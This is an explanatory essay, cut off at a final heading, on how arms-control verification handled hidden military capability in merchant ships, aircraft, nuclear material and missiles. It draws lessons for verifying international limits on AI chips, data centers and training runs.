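# Verifying that civilian infrastructure hides no forbidden capability: arms-control practice and AI agreements

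## What has to be verified, and why absence is hard to show

When states agree to limit a weapon, each wants to know whether the others are complying. Verification means gathering and judging evidence about whether they are. It is hardest for dual-use items, which have both permitted civilian uses and forbidden or military ones, because a state can hide a forbidden capability inside something it is allowed to keep. Arms controllers have faced this problem with merchant ships, satellites and vaccine plants. An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would face it with data centers, trained models and commercial software.

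The *Zhong Da 79*, a 97-meter Chinese cargo ship, reached a Shanghai shipyard on November 8, 2025. Some weeks later it carried 15 containers with 60 missile launch tubes, according to *Chinese Q Ship*, an analysis on the naval site Covert Shores. The War Zone's *Chinese Cargo Ship Packed Full Of Modular Missile Launchers Emerges* reported that this was two-thirds the number of launch cells on an early *Arleigh Burke* destroyer of the US Navy. Naval News' *Container Ship Turned Missile Battery Spotted in China* counted at least 48 tubes and confirmed from satellite images that the ship was at the shipyard. By early January a catapult for combat drones had replaced most of the tubes, apparently within days, according to The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Container Ship Gets Mobile Launch Track for Drone Fighters* (2026).

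The *Zhong Da 79* lay in plain view in downtown Shanghai with a frigate's radar on top, and *Chinese Q Ship* interprets it as a demonstration that used containers more for convenience than disguise. If a treaty had banned missiles on merchant ships, an inspector who boarded it in October would have correctly reported an ordinary freighter. In December, opening one launcher container would have proved a breach. But finding washing machines in a thousand containers on other ships would not have proved that the next container held no missiles.

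Inspectors can prove that a forbidden capability exists by finding it once, but finding nothing only makes its absence more likely. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons, says in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) that it is "not possible to provide absolute assurance". The agency therefore aims for "credible assurances".

How credible verification must be is a political choice. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered three. Each number reflected how much remaining doubt that government would accept, rather than a seismologist's calculation.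 The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Verification can be useful even when it cannot provide certainty. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, explains that verification detects breaches, deters them, and lets honest parties show that they are honest. Deterrence does not require perfect detection, because a cheat cannot know whether or when inspectors will notice. The handbook also warns that a cheat may welcome inspectors to get a "clean bill of health". It distinguishes monitoring, which is the collection of information, from verification, which includes judging what the information means.

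Detection also has to come in time. Arms controllers use the term "conversion time" for how long it takes to turn a permitted object into a forbidden one. The IAEA estimates that a state could make the metal parts of a nuclear bomb in 7 to 10 days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, and in 3 to 12 months from the low-enriched uranium that most power reactors use. If inspectors visit only once a year, a state could start and finish the faster conversion between visits.

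### Three questions for a verifier

Most agreements begin with a declaration, in which each party lists what it has and where. A state that wants to cheat can then do so in three places, and each gives the verifier a question:

- Are there undeclared sites?
- Is a declared site doing undeclared work?
- Can a permitted object do something forbidden?

Arms controllers judge a declaration by its correctness (what the party declared is true) and its completeness (the party declared everything it should have). In nuclear inspection, according to IAEA training material, correctness means that no declared material is missing, and completeness means that no undeclared material exists. An inspector can test correctness by going to the listed place and measuring, but completeness concerns places that aren't on any list.

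The IAEA's early system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, as Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Iraq came close to a bomb while inspections were going on. After the discoveries there in the early 1990s, the IAEA set out to give assurance about undeclared activities too. A reform program begun in 1993 led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access and requires states to declare more. In 1999 the agency drew its first "broader conclusion", the finding that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use. Even this conclusion rests on the IAEA having found no indication of diverted material, of undeclared production at declared plants, or of undeclared activity anywhere in the state.

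Outsiders have often revealed hidden sites. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons program, which was banned under the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty with no inspectors (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear systems, including those with the Additional Protocol. That is encouraging, but a hidden plant that nobody ever found would not appear in the record.

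Undeclared work at a declared site can be hard to see even when inspectors visit regularly. The IAEA gives the example of an operator who secretly adds extra uranium to a reactor under inspection, lets the reactor turn some of it into plutonium, and takes it out. All the declared fuel is still there.

The question about permitted objects is whether a permitted object or site has a concealed capability, meaning an ability to do something forbidden that is neither declared nor visible. Nuclear inspectors mostly avoid this question. The IAEA has based its inspection rules on the assumption that any state may be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, so it counts the material and does not try to determine whether the state has that ability. With a cargo ship or an AI model, the ability itself may be in dispute.

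Researchers on AI agreements divide the problem in much the same way. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want a verifier to establish that declared uses of computing power follow the rules, that the work of known data centers is fully accounted for, and that nobody is hiding data centers or large, scattered collections of chips. They include tests on the models themselves under declared uses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sorts most of its 28 candidate methods by whether they target covert projects, declared high-risk organizations or the use of declared chips.

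The tools for verification come largely from arms control. States look for hidden sites with national technical means, such as their own satellites and signals intelligence, which they use without the other side's help. A party can also request a challenge inspection at short notice at a site it suspects. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the suspected state may not refuse it, according to Wasil and colleagues. Managed access means inspection under agreed restrictions that protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. How well these tools work depends partly on how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one (distinguishability). It also depends on how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology (integration), because this affects how much an inspection reveals.

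### What there is to inspect in AI

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly running data through the model, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and modify it.

Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, which AI chips are built to do fast. Analysts count these chips in H100-equivalents, named after a chip from the American company Nvidia, and measure the size of a training run by its total arithmetic operations, or FLOP. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. A training run that uses ten thousand H100s at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers house this many chips in data centers, which need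 a lot of power and cooling. The large-scale work that Baker and colleagues want to oversee takes thousands of chips for several months.

AI chips do the same arithmetic whatever the purpose. A chip that trains a model to predict protein shapes can also train one to plan cyberattacks, and a data center that serves a chatbot can train a different model if its internal network is fast enough. The operator only has to load different software, so an inspector walking the aisles would see identical racks. Model weights are especially hard to verify because no one can yet reliably tell what a model can do by reading them. Testers rely on elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. If an attempt fails, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the way to elicit it.

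Daley's test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and would forbid any such run that was undeclared or unmonitored. A breach could happen in a data center nobody knew of, or in a declared one with incomplete logs. If the agreement also restricted what models may be able to do, a properly declared run could still produce a forbidden model. Methods for checking all this exist on paper and partly in practice. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, describes them as varying in maturity and needing more testing.

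### How many sites to visit

Suppose the verifier has a list of N sites, cannot visit them all, and fears that r of them are cheating. If inspectors visit n sites at random, any one violator escapes with probability 1 − n/N. All r of them escape with probability of about (1 − n/N)^r. Call the risk of missing every violator that the verifier will accept β. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

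n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r)).

The IAEA uses this formula to decide how many containers or fuel assemblies to measure. For a 95 percent chance (β = 0.05) of catching at least one violator among 1,000 sites, inspectors need to visit about 259 sites if there are ten violators and 950 if there is only one. The table gives the number of visits for 1,000 sites, rounded up. The IAEA calls 50 and 90 percent its medium and high verification levels.

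| Violators among 1,000 sites | 50% chance of catching one | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 900 | 950 |
| 2 | 293 | 684 | 777 |
| 5 | 130 | 370 | 451 |
| 10 | 67 | 206 | 259 |
| 100 | 7 | 23 | 30 |

Sampling takes few visits to detect widespread cheating but is nearly useless against a lone cheat. A longer list of sites does not reduce the share that inspectors must visit. With ten violators among 10,000 sites, they must still visit 26 percent, which is now 2,589 sites.

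The verifier can work out r from the amount a violator would need. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb might take. If each canister in a store holds 2 kilograms, a thief must empty four, so r is 4. The thief can instead take a little from each of many canisters. Inspectors are then more likely to pick a tampered one but less likely to notice, because the shortfall may be smaller than their instruments can measure. A state training a forbidden model would prefer to concentrate its chips, and if one building can hold all it needs, r is 1.

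The formula assumes that inspectors choose sites at random. If they visit every fifth site on the list, or announce their route, a cheater can put the forbidden work at a site they won't visit. The formula also assumes that inspectors never miss a violation at a site they visit. If they recognize a violation only 80 percent of the time, the 259 visits become 324, and a lone violator has a one-in-five chance of escaping even if they visit every site. Finally, it assumes that nothing is moved between sites during the inspections. The IAEA has had to allow for operators who borrow material from a neighboring plant while inspectors count, so it sometimes inspects both plants at once.

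The list of sites also has to be complete, because a hidden site that is not on it cannot be selected, however many visits the verifier makes. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the research group Epoch AI has publicly identified the facilities that house only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Governments presumably know of more. Even after a round of visits that finds no violations, how far suspicion should fall depends on how likely cheating seemed beforehand.

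### From ships, satellites and factories to AI

A data center is most like a factory. The same fermenters can make vaccines or germ weapons, so an inspector has to find out what they have been used to make. In nuclear plants, inspectors can also account for the material, which they can't do in a data center. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track, as Baker notes, and the amount that enters a plant should match the amount that leaves plus the amount that remains. A data center takes in electricity and data and produces files. The nearest substitute would be to check that the declared computing jobs add up to the work the chips did, as estimated from their power use, but Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems with that.

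A spacecraft that can approach another to repair it can also approach to damage it, so other states judge it largely by its behavior. Testers judge AI models the same way. But anyone with a good telescope or radar can track a satellite's maneuvers, while outsiders cannot observe a model running on its owner's machines.

Commercial products are closer to the merchant ship, an ordinary carrier that can take on a military load. But such a load is easier to detect on a ship than in software. The launch tubes on the *Zhong Da 79* were about 7 meters long, and someone had to lift them aboard within sight of a city. A software product can gain a function through an overnight update, or include one from the start that only a particular customer can unlock.

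The comparison between arms control and AI is weakest on copying. A treaty can limit the number of missiles because each one takes a factory, time and money to build, but a model's weights cost almost nothing to copy and fit on a few drives. Once an undeclared training run has finished, inspectors may find the data center and shut it down without finding the model.

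## Deciding whether a limit can be checked at all

A state may refuse inspectors even when it has no forbidden weapons to hide. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to the risk that inspections would expose Saddam Hussein's security arrangements. The office that had concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security, and a search of the presidential palaces would have revealed how to get past his guards. The United States was meanwhile helping people who wanted to overthrow the regime, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

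Coe and Vaynman, who are political scientists, build a bargaining model around this problem. One state might arm in secret, and another wants to know whether it is doing so. In a "closed" deal the second state relies on its own spies and satellites. In an "open" deal the first state also admits inspectors or reports information. Either way, cheating has to be a bad bet. Suppose that a secret effort to arm costs k in each period and succeeds with probability λ, and that monitoring detects it with probability τ. The deal can hold only if

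δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is the cheat's expected gain. G is how much better off the cheat would be, after the deal collapsed, with the new weapon than without it. The left side is the cheat's expected loss. S is what both sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and the monitoring state can offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. It withdraws the reward if monitoring detects the effort to build the weapon or if the finished weapon is discovered. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the next period.

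With λ = 0.1, k = 1, S = 10 and δ close enough to 1 to ignore, monitoring must catch at least 22 percent of attempts per period if G is 40, and at least 67 percent if G is 80. Monitoring has to be closer when a cheat stands to gain more, so Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of zero nuclear weapons to need closer monitoring than a limit of one hundred.

This inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring. Open deals also have a maximum, because inspectors learn things that would help their own government in a war. Beyond some level of access, the inspecting state would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. The inspected state can foresee this, so it won't allow that much access. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no maximum, and in the model the two sides could always reach a deal, however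 tempting it was to cheat.

In 1932 the British Admiralty thought that caps on the number of warships needed no inspectors, since nobody could hide a battleship. But it feared that inspections for wider limits would reveal how far some British stocks of war material had dwindled. France would not accept limits on land and air forces without inspections, and the powers never agreed on any such limits. The United States and the Soviet Union later had the same trouble with inspections for intermediate-range missiles. The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides signed the 1987 treaty only after agreeing to narrower inspections.

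Coe and Vaynman examine three rivalries that account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off clearly mattered in some very large cases. It is harder to say how often it was the main obstacle. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics a more central role. According to New Books Network, it argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements possible.

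### Distinguishability and integration

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), describe technologies by the two properties introduced above, distinguishability and integration. They judge distinguishability by four attributes:

- **Physical characteristics.** A warship differs from a freighter in size, shape and materials, while some biological agents are microscopic whatever their purpose.
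- **Development pathways.** Military and civilian versions may come from the same equipment and methods, or from different ones.
- **Deployment patterns.** Armed forces may keep and operate the technology in ways that civilians don't.
- **Conversion speed.** A slow conversion gives other states more time to notice.

A technology's integration can be measured by its range of uses and its marginal cost. Nuclear technology has a few important uses, while aircraft have many, and cheap technologies spread further. Integration matters because an inspector who examines a widely used technology also learns about everything else that relies on it or is located near it. For example, a visit to a civilian drone factory could reveal how many military drones the country could build in wartime.

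Scoring both properties as high or low gives four zones. Vaynman and Volpe place 24 weapon technologies in them. Five of the technologies changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes.

| Zone | Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | High | Low | 2, including long-range rockets since 1970 | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
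| Detection constraint | Low | Low | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities, or no agreement |
| Disclosure constraint | High | High | 16, including warships and aircraft | Agreements checked by national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Dead zone | Low | High | 5, including cyber weapons and recent drones | No agreement, or one without verification |

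Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support and the other five as neutral. No episode counts against the theory, partly because of how the cases were coded. Vaynman and Volpe themselves scored the technologies, decided which attributes mattered most in each case and judged how well each case fit the theory. They count motor vehicles as strong support, although their summary table lists no attempt to limit them.

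Chemical and biological technology are a bigger problem for the theory. In recent decades both have the same scores: military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology is niche in the armed forces but widespread in the civilian economy. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put chemical technology, which has an intrusive inspection system, in the detection zone and biotechnology, which has none, in the dead zone. The Chemical Weapons Convention is therefore evidence that states will sometimes let inspectors into a large civilian industry.

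### How long-range rockets became easier to limit

A technology can move from one zone to another. In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defenses. But the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, as an American intelligence estimate had noted in 1962, so the Soviet Union could have turned a stock of space rockets into missiles.

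The American plan, described in Vaynman and Volpe's online appendix, therefore covered both missiles and space boosters. Each side would declare its factories for both, give notice of every launch, let observers see the rocket beforehand and explain what each booster was for. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials also had private doubts, because inspectors might have learned about the design of American warheads.

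By the early 1970s, space rockets and missiles had become less alike. Space launchers were larger, still burned liquid fuel and spent days on well-known pads before launch. The superpowers were putting their missiles in hardened silos, and later on mobile launchers, so that they would survive an attack. As a side effect, verification became easier. In the SALT talks of the 1970s, the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits that each could check by itself.

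Coe and Vaynman instead attribute the success of the first SALT agreement to better reconnaissance satellites. Vaynman and Volpe answer that satellites had already found the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962. They argue that what had changed by 1971 was American analysts' ability to tell missiles from space launchers by their design and sites. But a government can use those differences only if it can photograph them, and satellites improved over the same years, so one case isn't enough to separate the two causes.

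The difference may also fade again. Iran launched a satellite from a mobile launcher in 2020 and has since tested solid-fuel orbital rockets. Spacecraft stopped being distinguishable around 1970, and three later rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall in the dead zone. Any sign that a system is military will probably lie inside its code, so a verifier would need access to its inner workings. AI will also be part of so many weapons and products that even a limited look could expose other secrets. They suggest that governments regulate behavior instead, because outsiders can observe its effects. But a state can then respond to a violation only after it has done damage.

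This forecast is about military AI systems, but most proposals for AI agreements would count something that comes earlier, such as chips, data centers or training runs. The data set covers little of this, because Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, as well as means of production as a separate category. In a quick illustrative coding in the appendix, they rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put both in the dead zone too. But they also caution against treating such technologies as evidence for the theory, since states had little reason to limit them.

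Vaynman and Volpe count production when it belongs to a particular weapon, and their nuclear case is mainly about making uranium and plutonium for bombs. Coe and Vaynman explain that this is a good step to limit because the plants are large, few and slow, while turning the material into a weapon is quick, takes little space and can pass for ordinary explosives testing. So whether a goal is verifiable can depend on which step the agreement limits. For AI, a limit on large training runs may be checkable where a limit on the military use of finished models is not. The analogy is imperfect, because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces, but inspecting a data center may reveal a lot.

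Daley reaches a similar view by considering the hardware, writing that frontier computing "sits uneasily between the cases" of silo-based missiles and biotechnology. A training cluster is a large industrial installation with a concentrated supply chain, which makes it easier to monitor. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how fast the country could mobilize computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. Better analysis software can help a monitor spot a forbidden run, but the same software can also be used to work out a laboratory's schedule from its compliance reports.

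Daley's argument weakens the dead-zone forecast but doesn't overturn it. A limit on large training runs is easier to observe than a limit on military AI, but the technology is just as integrated. Vaynman and Volpe's scheme would therefore place such a limit closer to the zone of warships and aircraft, where states relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. Even then, only the building and its power supply are easier to observe, and telling a training run from ordinary service to users still takes information from inside.

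Training computation also becomes a less reliable measure of ability over time. More efficient methods produce the same ability with less computation, and a finished model can gain abilities without more training by computing for longer on each problem. Daley therefore defends training computation as a near-term warning sign. The agreement in Daley's example is easier to accept because it is mainly meant to provide warning and doesn't cap development. It would still appeal only to governments that don't expect a small lead to become permanent, because that expectation makes G in Coe and Vaynman's inequality very large.

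### What treaty data add

Technology only partly explains how closely states have monitored each other. In its call for the *Research Sprint* (2026), the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament center at Uppsala University, invited researchers, students and practitioners to analyze its treaty data. About 60 people worked online in small teams for two days that April. Their blog posts, including the numbers, should be read as exploratory.

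Who inspects varies with the number of parties to a treaty. Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases, and international bodies inspected in 4.9 percent. In treaties with more members, international bodies inspected in 47.4 percent of cases. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, also found that the number of parties was the best predictor of inspector type, though both studies used data from the same center. All ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, such as monitoring satellites, were in bilateral treaties, so a clause protecting satellite monitoring in this way would be new in an AI agreement among many states.

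Tefera, Kumar and colleagues report in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that nearly 40 percent of 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 had no oversight. Their heading gives this as 40 percent of all regulated weapons, but they counted agreements, large and small alike. A lack of formal oversight doesn't prove that a limit was uncheckable. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, but intelligence services could still follow what the shipyards were building. The trend is more worrying for new proposals. Tefera and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

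*Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, scores the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The highest scores went to two treaties on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, START I (58.69) and New START (56.84). The INF treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range land-based missiles, scored 53.74, the Iran nuclear deal 48.82, and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82.

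The score combines six features: the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, provisions for national technical means, and how much of a weapon's life cycle the treaty covers. Miars and colleagues chose the weights themselves, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. The score describes what a treaty provides for, not how well inspectors caught cheating.

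Treaties on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones. Miars and colleagues still conclude that politics explains the scores better than danger does, because of the exceptions. Biological weapons are dangerous but their treaty scores low, while the Open Skies treaty on observation flights scores above the high-risk average. They think the highest-scoring treaties came from a rivalry in which both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. This is plausible, but the score doesn't measure politics, and Vaynman and Volpe's theory explains some of the same results. They place long-range missiles in their permissive zone and biotechnology in their dead zone. The INF treaty fits their theory less well because they regard shorter-range missiles as highly integrated in the armed forces. They point out that the treaty's inspections ended after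 a set period.

### A checklist for a proposed AI limit

1. **What exactly does it limit?** Chips, training runs, model abilities and military uses need separate answers to the questions below.
2. **Do the parties want it?** If one of them expects a decisive lead from cheating, no acceptable level of monitoring may be enough.
3. **Can an outsider tell the forbidden activity from permitted ones?** Compare the equipment, how developers build it, how they use it and the conversion time.
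4. **What can each government see without help?** If that is enough to deter cheating, the agreement can do without inspectors.
5. **What else would inspectors learn?** List the military and commercial work that shares the site, the chips or the staff.
6. **Is there a level of access that is enough for one side and safe for the other?** If not, try limiting an earlier step, or a use whose effects outsiders can observe.
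7. **How soon will the answers change?** A training threshold needs a date for review, because methods improve.

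## Writing limits that show from outside: merchant ships and aircraft

States have to describe what they limit in terms that an observer can check. This is awkward for ships and aircraft because many qualities that make a good liner or airliner are also useful in war. Drafters have usually used a visible feature, such as a gun, a deck or a top speed, as a sign of the military ability that worried them.

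### Decks, guns and tonnage

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan. A navy could have evaded the caps by preparing merchant ships for war. Article XIV therefore banned peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, except for stiffening decks to carry guns of up to 6-inch calibre (HM Stationery Office, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1924).

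Anyone can measure the caliber of a gun, but the rest of the article was harder to apply because it covered preparations made "for the purpose of" converting a ship, and a strong deck or a wide hatch may also have a commercial purpose. Ships that already belonged to a navy had more freedom, since Article XI limited most warships to 10,000 tons but exempted supply ships, troop transports and other vessels not specifically built to fight.

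The definition of an aircraft carrier left another gap. The treaty text held by the National Library of New Zealand defines a carrier as a warship of more than 10,000 tons designed for the "specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft". In 1929 Japan began building the carrier *Ryūjō* with a planned displacement of about 8,000 tons, so it did not count toward the limits until a new treaty closed the gap in 1930. In the mid-1930s Japan also built two submarine tenders, *Tsurugizaki* and *Takasaki*, designed so that they could be converted, and both had become light carriers by early 1942.

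The Japanese navy also subsidized two large passenger liners, which became the carriers *Hiyō* and *Jun'yō* in 1942. Their designs included extra height between decks, room for more wiring, and a passenger layout that could be replaced by hangars. The shipyards began work in 1939, more than two years after the treaty expired, so the project broke no rule. Even if the treaty had still been in force, Article XIV might not have prevented it, because a foreign observer at the dockside would have seen a liner, and extra height between decks is not clearly a preparation for weapons.

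Later drafters relied more on physical features. The 1936 London treaty, which Japan did not sign, still described auxiliaries by their use, but according to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, a ship did not count as an auxiliary if it had a gun above 6.1 inches, more than eight guns above 3 inches, or fittings for launching torpedoes.

### Civil aircraft with a speed limit

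According to the German aviation-history group ADL, the Treaty of Versailles let Germany fly civil aircraft but not keep an air force. It also banned aircraft production for six months, and the Allies extended the ban. Before lifting it in May 1922, they had to define a civil aircraft, which they did by setting performance limits. An aircraft counted as military if, among other things, it could climb above 4,000 meters, fly faster than 170 km/h, carry more than 600 kilograms or fly without a pilot.

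Germany also had to declare its aviation factories and register all aircraft, pilots and student pilots, according to a 1922 newspaper report in the archive Papers Past. It could hold only as many engines and spare parts as its civil fleet needed.

*Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (Vocke, 2019) describes how enforcement began at the design stage. Manufacturers had to submit each design to an Allied committee before building it, and the committee also checked the factories. Some manufacturers submitted designs they had no definite plan to build, to keep their options open. The factory visits gave the Allies a good view of German technology, although Vocke is surprised by how little use they made of it.

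The Allies had reason to prefer measuring an aircraft's speed to relying on marks that could be moved or forged. In the two years before the rules, they had stamped approved aircraft, and German firms had cut the stamps out of wrecks and fitted them into better aircraft of the same type. Firms also forged engine numbers. During inspections, approved aircraft stood outside the hangars while newer ones were hidden in the buildings next door.

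The performance limits had a different weakness: civil aviation kept improving. In 1920 the Zeppelin works at Staaken completed a four-engined metal airliner for 12 to 18 passengers. It could exceed 200 km/h, and the best fighters of that year were hardly faster. The Allies applied the new definitions retroactively and had it scrapped in November 1922. They also ruled out old wartime aircraft that had little military value left. In another report in Papers Past, the director of the German manufacturers' association objected that no sharp line divided military from civil aircraft. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the airliner's speed supports his claim.

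By the time the rules lapsed in 1926, several firms had moved production abroad: Junkers to Russia and Sweden, Dornier to Switzerland and Italy, and Rohrbach to Denmark. The German government had subsidized these moves so that the firms would keep their skills. The limits held back aircraft built in Germany more than they held back German designers.

### Observable differences in SALT II

SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited long-range missiles and bombers, and each side would check compliance by national technical means. The drafters therefore had to ensure that anything that counted toward the limits looked different from anything that didn't. The text in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* does this in several ways.

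Under the treaty's type rules, if either side had tested a kind of launcher with a missile carrying several independently aimed warheads, every launcher of that kind counted as having such a missile, except test and training launchers. An analyst therefore did not need to know what was inside a particular silo. The treaty also counted all intercontinental missile launchers around two Soviet towns, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in that category. Such rules may count some launchers that hold a less capable missile. This puts the owner at a disadvantage, which the owner can avoid only by building a launcher that looks different.

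Every aircraft of a listed bomber type counted as a heavy bomber unless it had a **functionally related observable difference**, a visible difference showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job, such as the lack of a bomb bay. The Soviet Union agreed to give its 31 Myasishchev tankers, which shared an airframe with a bomber, such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

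The requirement was weaker for existing bombers that did not carry long-range cruise missiles, which only had to look different from those that did. The US Air Force later added a curved fairing to the wing roots of B-52s that carried the missiles. Satellite analysts could tell from the fairing which aircraft to count, but it did not stop an unmarked bomber from carrying a missile. The two sides simply agreed not to count the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter closely related to the Tupolev-95 bomber.

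Under the treaty, a missile counted as a new type if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw weight (roughly payload) differed by more than 5 percent from that of missiles already tested. A modernized silo could have at most 32 percent more internal volume. If the whole increase came from the diameter, the silo could be about 15 percent wider, since 1.15² is about 1.32. An analyst could check the width in a photograph taken during construction, and the treaty prohibited deliberate concealment that would impede such checks.

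The drafters chose a complete ban for surface ships, both merchant ships and warships. Neither side could develop, test or deploy ballistic missiles with a range above 600 kilometers, or launchers for them, on any vessel other than a submarine. Because the limit was zero, nobody had to count missiles or launchers, and a single sighting or test flight would have proved a breach.

Neither country ratified SALT II, but both honored its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Its definitions were therefore in use for some years, though they were never legally binding.

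### Cruise missiles at sea

This method did not suit cruise missiles, which fly on wings like small pilotless aircraft. SALT II classed them as long-range if they could fly more than 600 kilometers before running out of fuel. If one missile flew farther than that in a test, all missiles of its type counted as long-range. Shorter-range missiles had to look different from long-range ones. But a side could choose to test a long-range missile only over short distances, and a missile's fuel capacity doesn't necessarily show from outside. Podvig (2022), in *Exploring Options for Missile Verification*, considers range harder to verify for cruise missiles than for ballistic ones. He thinks a procedure for checking it could have resolved the later dispute over the INF treaty.

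A protocol to SALT II banned the deployment of long-range cruise missiles at sea and on land until the end of 1981, but allowed most flight tests. When the ban expired, the problem of counting the missiles returned. The American Tomahawk fitted an ordinary torpedo tube, so an observer could not tell by looking at a ship whether it carried Tomahawks. The nuclear and conventional versions of the missile also looked alike.

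The physicist Valerie Thomas examined how to verify limits on these missiles in the journal *Science & Global Security* in 1989. In a reply to her paper, Parmentola (1990), in *Using Shipboard Inspections to Monitor Limits on SLCMs*, argued that extra missiles would be very hard to hide from inspectors who could come aboard. His evidence was the layout of American ships:

- On frigates, destroyers, cruisers and battleships, no elevator could lift a Tomahawk from the lower decks. The decks were 10 to 12 feet apart, too close to turn a missile upright. Inspectors could concentrate on a few vertical shafts and large compartments near the top deck.
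- On attack submarines, they could check the torpedo room and take a random sample of the 12 vertical tubes, which the crew could not reload from inside.
- Aircraft carriers had more than 4,000 compartments, but only about 200 were suitable. Searching all of them would take 200 people a day.
- Ammunition ships could store many missiles and bring them up on deck, so they needed a more thorough search. The navy had about a dozen.

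A hidden missile would also have to be loaded into a launcher. Crews loaded Tomahawks in port with a crane, so a large crane aboard would be a warning sign. Parmentola makes a good case that a ship's structure limits where missiles can be. But he worked from public American plans and only inferred that Soviet ships, which had less spare room, would be at least as easy to search. Inspectors who found the missiles would still have to determine which were nuclear.

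In July 1989, American scientists invited by their Soviet counterparts placed a gamma-ray detector on a launch tube of the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 emit gamma rays of characteristic energies, and the detector picked up both through the closed tube. An inspector could therefore tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one without opening it or learning the details of the warhead's design, but only with an instrument next to it. In this test, though, the crew had let the scientists aboard and told them where the warhead was. A cheat could put shielding around a warhead, and an inspector would then have to treat the unexplained shielding as suspicious.

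### Missiles in containers

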